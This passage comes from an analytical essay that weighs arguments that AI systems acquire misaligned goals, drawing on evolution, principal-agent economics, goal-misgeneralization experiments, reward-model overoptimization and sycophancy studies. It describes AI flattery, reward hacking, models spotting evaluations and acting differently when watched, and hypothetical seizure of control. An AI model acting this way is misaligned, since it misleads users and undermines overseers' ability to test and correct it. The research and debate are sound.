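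Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw a related distinction between open-ended goals, such as maximizing pleasure, and closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, which are limited in space or time. Swamping is easier to imagine with an open-ended goal, since there is always more to gain. But a closed-ended goal could still swamp everything else if the system gave it enormous weight.

One very powerful system with a strange goal could cause a catastrophe even if no other system shared that goal. But predicting the catastrophe before anyone has built the system requires a reason to expect such a goal, and a pattern in how earlier systems' goals diverged from what their designers intended would be one.

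### Some hard cases

A robot with a faulty sensor may do great damage even when its goal is exactly what its designer intended. *A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives the example of MCAS, software that Boeing added to its 737 MAX airliners to lower the plane's nose when it seemed too high. On two flights, failed sensors gave MCAS incorrect readings, so it pushed the nose down when it should not have, and more than 300 people died.

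The post argues that MCAS was aligned because it did what its designers had built it to do with the information it received. One objection is that the plane as a whole, including its sensors, did not do what the designers wanted. The author agrees but maintains that MCAS itself was aligned. Another objection is that the designers would have wanted MCAS to ignore the bad data. The author replies that this confuses trying to do what people want with actually doing it.

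The dispute does not affect the substantive reading. Whether "the system" means the software or the whole plane, it fell short, and no part of it had crashing as a goal, so the crashes support only claim 1. The post goes too far in saying that MCAS was "genuinely trying" to do what its designers intended, since MCAS applied a rule to a sensor reading and did not search for anything. But a delivery robot that does search for routes, and drives into a canal because its camera is broken, belongs in the same place on the scale.

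Carlsmith gives the example of a share-trading system that pursues the right goal badly. It tries to make money, as its designer intends, but loses it because it is wrong about which shares will rise. He calls this unintended but not misaligned. Christiano suggested a complication to him: given the system's false beliefs, the designer would be better off if it were trying to *lose* money. So in one sense the system is trying to do something its designer does not want. Carlsmith answers that people have to judge objectives and abilities together, using common sense, and admits he has no rigorous way to separate problems with objectives from other problems.

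A shirking employee is higher on the scale. Suppose a clerk processes 40 forms a day when the manager is in the office and 10 when she is away. He can clearly do the work, so he probably has a goal the firm does not share, such as an easy afternoon. Many other clerks would diverge in the same direction, and the firm loses money. If he gets better at looking busy, it will lose more. So claims 2, 3 and 4 are true of him, though on a small scale. But he probably liked easy afternoons before the firm hired him, so his case shows that a designer can end up with an agent whose goals differ from its own, but not that the designer's methods produced those goals.

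An assistant that flatters is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. This is consistent with the idea that such systems learn to pursue approval, but it does not by itself show that approval is their goal.

Suppose a student shows a weak essay to an assistant, and the assistant calls it brilliant. The assistant may be trying to help but wrongly believe that she wants praise, in which case it will criticise the essay once she convincingly asks it to. It may instead have a reflex of praising whatever people show it, in which case it will keep praising the essay even when she is visibly annoyed. Or it may be seeking approval, in which case it will criticise the essay when she asks, because that pleases her, but keep quiet about a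 flaw that she would hate to hear about and is unlikely to notice.

An assistant has a rival goal only if it steers towards approval. The reflex is a regular bias, which developers might even predict from the way they trained the assistant, but regularity alone does not make it a goal. It therefore counts as a shortfall on the scale, although Shah and colleagues would probably call it misalignment, since they include instinctive biases.

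### What would count against each claim

Anyone who tests these claims has to define the intended goal first to avoid the hindsight problem Großmann describes. The phone company would have to write down what counts as solving a customer's problem before anyone reads the transcripts.

The sorting program from earlier may be a counterexample to claim 1, but there is unlikely to be one among assistants that handle open-ended requests.

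Researchers can test claim 2 by putting a system in situations where the intended goal and a likely rival goal would lead to different actions. The phone company could see what its assistants do when the true answer will earn three stars and a soothing false one will earn five. If they keep giving the true answer, and their remaining errors disappear once they have better information, that is evidence that high ratings are not their goal.

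But it would not rule out every difference in goals. An assistant might still overvalue stars too slightly to affect any test, or have another unintended goal that nobody thought to test for. Großmann cites work by Agarwal showing that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, prove that an alignment property holds for an unlimited range of inputs. So if claim 2 covers differences of any size, it is almost as hard to refute as claim 1, even though it is about goals. Tests can still show that the difference is probably small in the situations they cover.

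Testing claim 3 requires many systems. Suppose a developer trains 20 assistants in the same way from different random starting points, then tests whether each gives too much praise or too little. If 11 lean towards too much and 9 towards too little, there is no sign of a systematic divergence. If at least 19 lean the same way, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 25,000 attempts. Researchers would still have to check that the assistants were pursuing a goal and did not merely share a bias.

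Counting the systems that have divergent goals shows how reliably the method produces them, but small samples can mislead. If a developer examines 100 assistants and finds none with divergent goals, the true rate could easily be 1 in 100, since at that rate more than a third of samples that size would contain none.

The best evidence for claim 4 is what happens as systems become more capable. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms caused by incompetence from those caused by "misdirected competence". A grid agent that learns more about its transmission lines should burn out fewer of them, but if its goal doesn't include serving town B, becoming more capable will not make it serve the town any better. It would count against the claim if designers decided in advance how large a loss would matter to them, and more capable systems stayed below that level even when the intended goal conflicted with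 rival goals.

Claim 5 is the hardest to test. In a simulation, researchers could offer a system larger and larger gains on the condition that it takes control away from people. Accepting a trivial gain would suggest underweighting. Refusing small gains but accepting a large, feasible one would suggest swamping. Consistent refusal would be evidence against both. Thorstad tried a simpler test with OpenAI's GPT-4o. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, with moral reasons.

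A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do if it had the power. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, so even a refusal in a realistic simulation may not predict what a model would do in the real world. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They judged the evidence for one of these properties, goal misgeneralization, "weakly plausible", and rated none of the studies highly on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They argue that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties, because that would mean giving a system a real opportunity to do the damage.

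## What evolution and human institutions show

Because the most realistic tests of AI systems would be too dangerous to run, many arguments about AI goals rely on optimizers that people can already study. Natural selection produced humans, but few humans try to spread their genes as widely as possible. Owners appoint managers, but few managers care only about the owners' profits. The inductive conclusion is that if every known way of producing capable agents has led to agents with aims of their own, training AI systems will probably do so too.

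*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* presents a narrower version of the argument that uses only one case. In this version, evolution is the only process known to have created general intelligence, and humans did not end up optimizing for what evolution had optimized for, so alignment does not happen by default.

A shortfall supports the substantive reading only if the system acquired its goal from the process that produced it and the divergence is large enough to matter.

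### Sweetness without sugar

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known version of the evolutionary argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Natural selection favours genes that produce more copies of themselves, whether through an animal's own offspring or its relatives' offspring. Yudkowsky and Soares call success at this "inclusive genetic fitness".

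Among early humans, people who liked sweet things ate more ripe fruit and honey, got more energy, and left more descendants. Selection therefore spread genes for liking sweetness. Genes for valuing energy, let alone descendants, were unnecessary because anyone who liked the taste got the energy anyway. Then chemists made sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy, and people bought it. People also kept wanting sex after contraception separated it from reproduction.

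The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the lesson as saying that people who know a mind was produced by selection or training can infer little about what it will want in other conditions. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* applies this to AI. Developers cannot directly give a system a desire to help people, so they reward something they can observe, such as expressions of approval. If the system later has more power than it had in training, it may find that drugging people gets more approval than helping them. Or it may have picked up a stranger preference, best satisfied by something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

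Here natural selection takes the place of the designer, the target is genetic fitness, and the acquired goals include sweet food, sex, status and family. Better information would not correct the divergence between these goals and the target, since biologists who can define inclusive fitness precisely still use condoms. Yudkowsky likewise noted, in an earlier essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects his writing, that the brain makes sex enjoyable whether or not it is likely to produce a child. The divergence is also systematic, since billions of people share these tastes.

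Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, that wanting children does not make people aligned with natural selection. Sperm banks pay men to donate, whereas men who wanted to spread their genes would pay the banks. Most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, without changing the child's personality. They expect most parents to accept it eventually, though these parents would then pass on no DNA to the children they love.

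In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares poses a harsher thought experiment, asking whether readers would agree to die at once if something then used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Someone whose only goal was genetic fitness would gladly accept. Both thought experiments rely on guesses about what people would choose, although sperm banks do exist.

### How large the gap is

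Jacob Cannell draws the opposite conclusion in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He measures a species' success by how many copies of its genes exist, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. That seems about right, since there are roughly 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He says the human population has grown enormously even though contraception is at least 5,000 years old. Cannell argues that AI would be a wild success if it served its makers as well as humans have served their genes.

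He also argues that if intelligence regularly turned species away from reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders stopped breeding. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because perhaps no earlier species got that far. Cannell himself acknowledges that humans could not exist if their own ancestors had died out this way, so the one case they can observe was bound to look like a success.

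One commenter objected that Cannell had the wrong target. Selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, not their total number, and a gene's share can rise while its number falls. Suppose a gene helps its carriers outbreed their neighbours but makes everyone less fertile. In a population of 1,000 animals that reproduce by cloning, half carry the gene. Each animal would leave one offspring on average if the gene were absent. Because of the gene, carriers leave 0.98 and the others leave 0.88, so the next generation has 490 carriers and 440 others. The population has shrunk to 930, but the gene's share has risen from 50 percent to almost 53 percent. Selection will keep favouring this gene even if the gene eventually destroys the species.

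Another reader thought relative share was an odd measure of success, since a gene could reach the maximum by cutting a population from a million to ten, provided all ten survivors carried it. Cannell replied that the exact measure did not affect his point, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable one. He also argued that selection acts on larger groups as well as within them. The reader who objected answered that most selection happens within a gene pool. The hindsight problem applies here too, except that it now makes every system aligned, because no search can miss its target if people declare that the target was whatever extreme outcome the search produced.

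Even if the two sides agreed on the measure, they would be using different baselines. Humans have done extraordinarily well compared with other apes, but badly compared with what they could do if they tried. A healthy man, for example, could have far more children if he spent his life donating to sperm banks. Similarly, a company might be delighted with an AI system that earned it 10,000 times as much as the previous one, even if the system could have earned a million times as much.

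So Cannell can be right about the outcome while Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the goal. Human evolution is good evidence that a process can select for one thing and produce agents that consistently want other things. It is much weaker evidence that the designer would regret the result, because by Cannell's measure the result has so far been excellent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap to widen as technology offers more ways to get what people like without spreading genes, and they point to falling birth rates. One of Cannell's commenters replied that the world still averaged 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and that groups with more children would replace groups with fewer. Another doubted that this replacement could keep up with technology and culture, which change much faster than genes. Cannell answered that a forecast of human extinction can't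 be used as evidence that humans will go extinct.

### Whether evolution has an aim

Another objection is that evolution has no aims, so nobody can be misaligned with it. Natural selection is what happens when some genes leave more copies than others. It has no goal of maximizing human fitness that condoms could frustrate. Its supposed target is also disputed. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* pointed out that in standard biology, inclusive fitness belongs to organisms, while genes have frequencies in a population.

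Defenders of the analogy can accept most of this. They need only assume that selection preserved some genes and discarded others according to a consistent criterion. They can then ask whether the resulting animals pursue that criterion, without supposing that selection intended anything for them.

But this answer limits what evolution can show about misalignment, because both readings of the claim refer to a designer's aims and evolution has none. Evolution can show that selecting for something need not produce agents that want it, but not how often a designer will miss an aim, since a designer can look at what the process has produced, dislike it, and change the process. Natural selection has no developer who could notice that the first humans like sweetness for its own sake and start again.

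Whether humans meet the criterion also depends on which environments it covers. Early humans reproduced in a world without sucralose, so selection could not act on how they would respond to it. A liking for sweetness served fitness very well in the environments where selection took place, but humans miss the target badly if it is fitness in every possible environment. A developer, unlike evolution, can decide which environments to include.

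### Dogs and genomes

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that AI training resembles dog breeding more than natural selection, because breeders and developers both choose the environment and the behaviour they reward. Over some ten thousand years alongside humans, dogs have developed smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Seeing a human face also causes a strong release in dogs of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

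Dog breeders are real designers, and they wanted an animal that works or lives well with people. Dogs came to want human company, and the gap between their goals and what breeders intended is small enough that people let dogs sleep in their children's bedrooms. Some gap remains, since a collie that chases cars has the urge its breeders wanted but applies it where nobody wants it. Still, dogs count against the idea that designers' attempts to shape what an animal cares about generally fail.

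The author admits that the reassurance has limits, since superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with ideal owners who played with them all day. No dog has ever had the power to do this, so dog breeding has not tested the possibility. But people breeding dogs for great intelligence would also have many generations in which to correct what the dogs wanted. Paul Christiano has made a similar suggestion about breeding humans to be friendly. He thought that if the smartest of the currently friendly people carefully supervised the process throughout, it would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond present human abilities.

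Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the evolution analogy for a more technical reason. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to eventually automate all valuable work, so they have a financial stake. Their objection concerns gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. A network contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. After the network processes some examples, gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would have affected the network's score, then nudges each one in the direction that would have improved the score.

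Natural selection has much coarser control over a brain than direct training has over a network. It can change only the genome, which contains far less information than the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Barnett and colleagues compare this to training an algorithm that then trains a network. Quirks in the final network that were hard to predict from the first stage would not be surprising, but they would be little evidence about a network trained directly. Pope (2023) had earlier described the same bottleneck in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals go through billions of learning steps, then die and lose everything they have learned, while differences in reproduction slightly change the mix of traits in the next generation.

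Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is more like the learning inside a single brain, since both directly change the connections that determine behaviour, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for." In their example, a person who grows up in a culture where everyone regards lending money at interest as immoral will very likely come to share that view.

How far this undermines the analogy depends partly on how much of human psychology is learned, which is disputed. Answering CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that evolution mainly designs a learning algorithm, which then shapes the animal during its life. But he noted that another school, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning a smaller role, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to that view. If genes determine most of what people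 want, evolution shaped human goals more directly than Barnett and colleagues allow.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ, but they think the difference makes things worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, they put the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model they discuss, would take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. They argue that the genome was too small to encode a complete guide to pretending to be a friend, so it was simpler for evolution to produce people who really were friendly. A model trained by gradient descent has room for vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so in their view it can produce friendly conversation without being friendly. They compare this to predicting what a drunk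 person will say, which a system can learn to do without getting drunk.

This is a good reason not to infer a system's goals from its conversation alone. It also shows that developers can control every parameter without controlling the system's goals, because they adjust parameters according to behaviour, and several different goals may lead to the same behaviour in training. But the argument doesn't establish that gradient descent usually produces the wrong goal. It also weakens the analogy it is meant to defend. If evolution and gradient descent are so different that one produces friends and the other imitations of friends, then the outcome of evolution is weaker evidence about what will happen with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise caution with biological analogies.

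The selective-breeding post mentions another difference that favours AI developers. No animal could have evolved a desire for inclusive fitness as such, because genomes do not contain the concept, which humans took thousands of years to develop. Language models already have concepts such as human welfare, so training could in principle attach a model's motives to them. The post adds that understanding what developers want doesn't guarantee acting on it, but points to models that recognise when a distressed user is expressing an irrational belief and gently try to help.

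S.K., a forum user who answered the Mechanize essay, disputed the lending example by pointing out that many cultures have condemned extramarital sex and people have had it anyway. This is a fair reply if the question is how people behave. But Barnett and colleagues were also talking about what people come to believe and care about, and an adulterer may sincerely think adultery is wrong.

The slogan "you do get what you train for" has a more serious ambiguity. It can mean that developers get what their training rewards, or that they get what they intended. S.K. mentions a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose training was biased towards flattering users, although OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid flattery. If developers reward flattery and get a model that flatters, the slogan is true in the first sense but false in the second. The substantive reading requires only that it be false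 in the second sense. That reading would even be easier to defend if training reliably produced whatever it rewarded, because any consistent difference between the reward and the intention would then produce a consistent difference in goals.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues also argue that no evidence could count against the case Yudkowsky and Soares make. The book predicts that a mature AI's preferences will be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers trained it. Yet millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and users rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence, since developers trained the systems to seem friendly, and a system with any of many different goals could act that way.

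Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Many possible goals would lead someone to share food, but without specific evidence the suspicion is implausible. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing systems, not for a demonstration of a murderous superintelligence, and they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new observation only after the fact.

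S.K. answers that current systems could not survive without people or win a fight against them, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by attacking. If so, the lack of attacks is only weak evidence of good will. But it isn't evidence of hostility, just as never having had access to poison doesn't make a coworker more suspicious.

The comparison with the coworker also has a weakness. People know a lot about why humans share food, from their own motives and long experience of others, but they have much less experience of the motives of AI systems, which developers have deliberately trained to make a good impression. A better comparison might be a job applicant who has taken a course in appearing generous and then brings cookies to the interview. The cookies are still unlikely to contain poison, but they are weak evidence that the applicant is generous.

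The charge is fair against any version of the theory that treats kind behaviour as pretence and unkind behaviour as genuine. It does not apply to the evolution argument's central claim, that a system will pursue what training rewarded instead of what its developers wanted when the two differ. Researchers can test that claim on ordinary systems, as in the phone company example, and it would be less plausible if many systems in a row kept to the intended goal.

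Readers raised Mechanize's financial interest when *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One said it was hard to take the essay in good faith from people whose business is accelerating AI. Another replied that Yudkowsky and Soares also earn their living from their views. Barnett acknowledged he stood to profit far more than Yudkowsky, but said he had formed his core views before he could profit much and had argued for them in public since at least 2023. The financial interest gives readers reason to check the essay for omitted evidence, but how much information a genome can hold is a separate question.

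### What owners lose to managers

Human institutions seem to offer many more cases. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed one in which an owner (the principal) appoints a manager (the agent) to make decisions on the owner's behalf. They assumed that both look after their own interests, so the manager will not always choose what is best for the owner.

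Suppose a bakery would earn its owner $1,000,000 a year if the manager always decided as the owner wished. Left to himself, the manager flies business class, refurbishes his office and hires a cousin, which costs the owner $120,000. So the owner pays an auditor $20,000 to check the accounts. The manager also takes out a $5,000 insurance policy that compensates the owner if the manager steals, and the owner covers the cost through the manager's salary. The manager now gives up most of his extravagances, but the rest still cost the owner $30,000.

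Jensen and Meckling call the auditor's fee a monitoring cost and the insurance premium a bonding cost. The remaining $30,000 is the *residual loss*, which is what the owner still loses because the manager's decisions differ from the best ones for the owner. Agency costs are the sum of all three, here $55,000. The owner could eliminate the residual loss by hiring a full-time inspector for $50,000, but that would cost more than it would save, so a sensible owner accepts the loss even though everyone knows about it.

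Jensen and Meckling thought it was generally impossible to make an agent always choose what is best for the principal at no cost. Their theory therefore predicts that a residual loss will almost always exist. This establishes only the trivial reading of the claim that managers are always misaligned with owners, because even a one-dollar loss counts and the theory does not require real losses to be large. In the example, the loss is 3 percent of what the bakery could earn. Owners have sometimes lost whole companies to dishonest managers, but the evidence for that comes from those cases, not from the theory, and someone would have to count them to find out how common they are.

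A residual loss also doesn't show that appointing managers gives them new goals. Jensen and Meckling assume that managers have interests of their own, and the bakery's manager, like the shirking clerk, probably had his tastes before he took the job. Some appointments may change what people care about. For example, a manager who gets a bonus for sales may eventually pursue sales even after the bonus ends. That would support the substantive reading for that firm, but we couldn't detect it from the size of the loss alone.

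In the LessWrong thread about powerful non-AI agents, Christiano agreed that alignment is a natural problem for people who build institutions, but he was not convinced that the arguments for concern about AI apply to institutions. He thought much of the difficulty with AI comes from how people might build it, especially from searching for policies that behave well when tested. A company hires a manager whose motives are already broadly familiar, rather than creating one by adjusting billions of parameters until his behaviour scores well.

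He allowed that a more general worry about creating a new kind of agent that might come to rival humanity could apply about equally to institutions and AI before anyone looked at the details. But he thought institutions pose a much lower risk than AI, because they tend to be weak when they go against interests that all their stakeholders share. A company that set out to poison its own town would need employees to mix the poison and drive the trucks, and those employees live in the town. An AI system that could do the work itself would not depend on people, so the record of institutions offers limited grounds for either alarm or comfort about AI.

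### Whether the cases add up

An induction is stronger when its cases share a cause. Metals expand when heated because their atoms vibrate more widely, so experiments with iron and copper are evidence about zinc. Bridges, promises and marriages all break, but for different reasons, so divorce statistics don't help us estimate how long a bridge will last.

People came to like sucralose because selection had spread a taste for sweetness, which used to bring energy and no longer does. A manager overspends because he had his own interests before he was appointed and monitoring him is expensive. Calling both "misaligned" groups them by result, although the causes differ. Even if the evidence about managers were ten times stronger, it would hardly change what people should expect from a process like natural selection.

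Natural selection, employers and AI training all influence what an agent wants only indirectly. Selection depends on how many offspring survive, employers rely on interviews and accounts, and training uses a system's outputs. An unintended goal can therefore persist as long as it leads to the right behaviour while the process is running. This is a reason to expect that some AI systems will acquire such goals. How often they do will depend on how many goals fit the observed behaviour and which of these the training method favours, and examples from evolution and human institutions cannot establish either.

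Human evolution, the case closest to the creation of general intelligence, does not provide a rate of misalignment either. Because all eight billion people inherited their tastes from the same ancestors, they are closer to one trained model running on eight billion computers than to eight billion separately trained models. Other species add little evidence, since a squirrel could not aim at genetic fitness even if that would help it. Its failure to do so is not evidence about agents that can understand their target.

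The list of cases also leaves out successes. People notice and write books about managers who steal and government offices that serve only themselves, but they seldom write about a night nurse who checks on every patient with no supervisor in the building, or a clerk who processes just as many forms when his manager is away. The argument also usually omits dogs, and most of the children who grow up speaking their parents' language and sharing many of their values. Nobody has drawn a random sample of designers and counted how many got agents with the goals they wanted.

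Defenders of the induction could reply that none of these successes is complete. The nurse sometimes cuts a round short, the collie chases cars, and children reject some of what their parents believe. If such small differences count as misalignment, the premise that every known optimizer has produced misaligned agents is true only on the trivial reading, and it can support only a trivial prediction about AI. If only large and harmful differences count, the nurse and most dogs are counterexamples, and by Cannell's measure humanity may be one too.

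## What trained AI systems show

Researchers can train the same kind of AI system many times, change one detail, and count how often the result does something they did not intend, whereas they cannot rerun human evolution. The cause of each failure matters as much as the count, because a system can make mistakes or score well on a faulty proxy without having acquired a goal of its own.

### The coin and the keys

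The best-known demonstration of an acquired goal uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with numerical rewards. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the far end.

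The reward was correct, since it was for the coin itself, and the agents were still skilled. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards could not favour one goal over the other.

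The coin had also always lain next to a wall, so the agents may have been heading for the wall. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. But the agent also had a second network, the critic, which estimated future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. One training process had therefore given two parts of the same agent different substitutes for the coin, and both would have been hard to predict even for someone who knew the exact reward.

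In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so picking up every key made sense. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

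*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game to show why training can miss this. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake does almost as well as one that values only chests, because it soon runs out of keys to collect and opens chests instead. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys it doesn't need to open the chests. The paper calls levels like the second *distinguishing*. A developer who trains an agent only on non-distinguishing levels has no evidence about which of the two goals it has.

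These results go beyond claim 2, that a system's goals differ from the intended ones. The behaviour was also systematic, since it was consistent when the researchers retrained the agents from different random starting points. But how often it happened depended heavily on the training levels, and placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of them greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that made an agent pursue the coin without any information about rewards in the new levels, although the agent kept learning while playing them.

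Varying the training environment was less effective in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, then placed it at random within larger and larger regions around that corner. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location had become unreliable in training too.

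The researchers designed these games to test whether the failure could happen, so the results cannot show how common it is elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions necessary for the failure. Training must be varied enough to make the system competent, and there must be a proxy that matches the target in training but not afterwards. They expect most real problems to meet both conditions, but stress that meeting them does not guarantee the failure.

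Whether an agent's goal has misgeneralized depends on what its designers intended, so the intended goal has to be specified beforehand. In one maze experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. Its goal had misgeneralized if the designers wanted it to find lines, but it had done well if they wanted it to find yellow things.

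Langosco and colleagues propose a way to test whether such agents have goals at all. They compare how well two hypotheses predict a system's movements, one that it is heading for some reward and the other that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. They tried this on movements they had constructed on a small grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started from somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems. It also does not show how a system works inside, and the researchers do not claim that their agents had learned to search for options the way an optimizer does.

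### Harder optimization, worse results

Sometimes the reward itself is wrong. Thorstad mentions a system that was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top when the system let go, so the system stood the brick on its end and let it fall. The flawed reward explains this failure, so there is no need to ask whether the system picked up some further goal.

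Language models offer a less obvious version of the problem. Developers often train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this adjustment goes too far. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized language models to score highly on the proxies and checked the answers with the gold model.

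At first both scores rose. After a certain point, the gold score fell while the proxy score went on rising. One of the methods they tested was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score, R, then followed a simple formula:

> R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. When d reaches 5, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000,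 and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with log d in place of the second d.

This is strong evidence that optimizing a flawed proxy can do predictable harm, but it isn't evidence that the model acquired a goal. Best-of-*n* doesn't change the language model, so the harm comes from using the proxy to choose among its answers. Reinforcement learning does change the model and might give it new goals, but the relationship between the proxy and gold scores was similar under both methods. A developer therefore can't tell from a gold score that rises and then falls whether the model has acquired the goal of getting high scores.

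Greater ability did not make overoptimization worse in this experiment. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. But two sizes of a model from the GPT-3 generation are weak evidence for a general rule, and the gold scores came from a network, not a person.

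*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for the true score. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' experiment as the closest forerunner of its own work, but criticizes research in this area for often taking the proxy as given instead of asking how far developers can safely optimize with the preference data they have.

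None of these studies measured how often the decline occurs across different tasks. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure this with thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids to cross and branching trees to explore. In each one they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at varying distances from it. Then they optimized each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. They call this decline common, "albeit not universal".

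Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Together, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces and corners. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policy for it is the corner furthest in that direction. If the proxy points in nearly the same direction as the true reward, optimizing either one leads to the same corner, so optimizing the proxy does no harm. If the angle between them is too wide, optimizing the proxy first increases the true reward and then reduces it. From this, they derived a rule for stopping optimization early that provably avoids the decline.

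A decline that occurs in about one case in five is hard to call reliable. But the figure counts even tiny declines, and it would change with a different mix of proxies. Pan and colleagues' rate of five in nine, mentioned earlier, came from proxies that researchers built by hand. Developers don't pick rewards at random or look for bad ones, so neither figure is an estimate of how often developers fail.

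### Random errors and systematic ones

If a language model had an unintended goal, its errors should mostly be in the same direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) tests this by splitting a model's error into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the random part.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of an AI system's error that comes from variance, rather than bias, its *incoherence*. Suppose customers keep asking a shop's assistant how many days a parcel will take, and the right answer is 10. An assistant that always says 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0 percent. An assistant that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 100 percent. If an assistant says 11 half the time and 15 the other half, its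 answers average 13, which gives a squared bias of 9. They also vary around that average, which adds a variance of 4, so the total error is 13 and the incoherence is about 31 percent.

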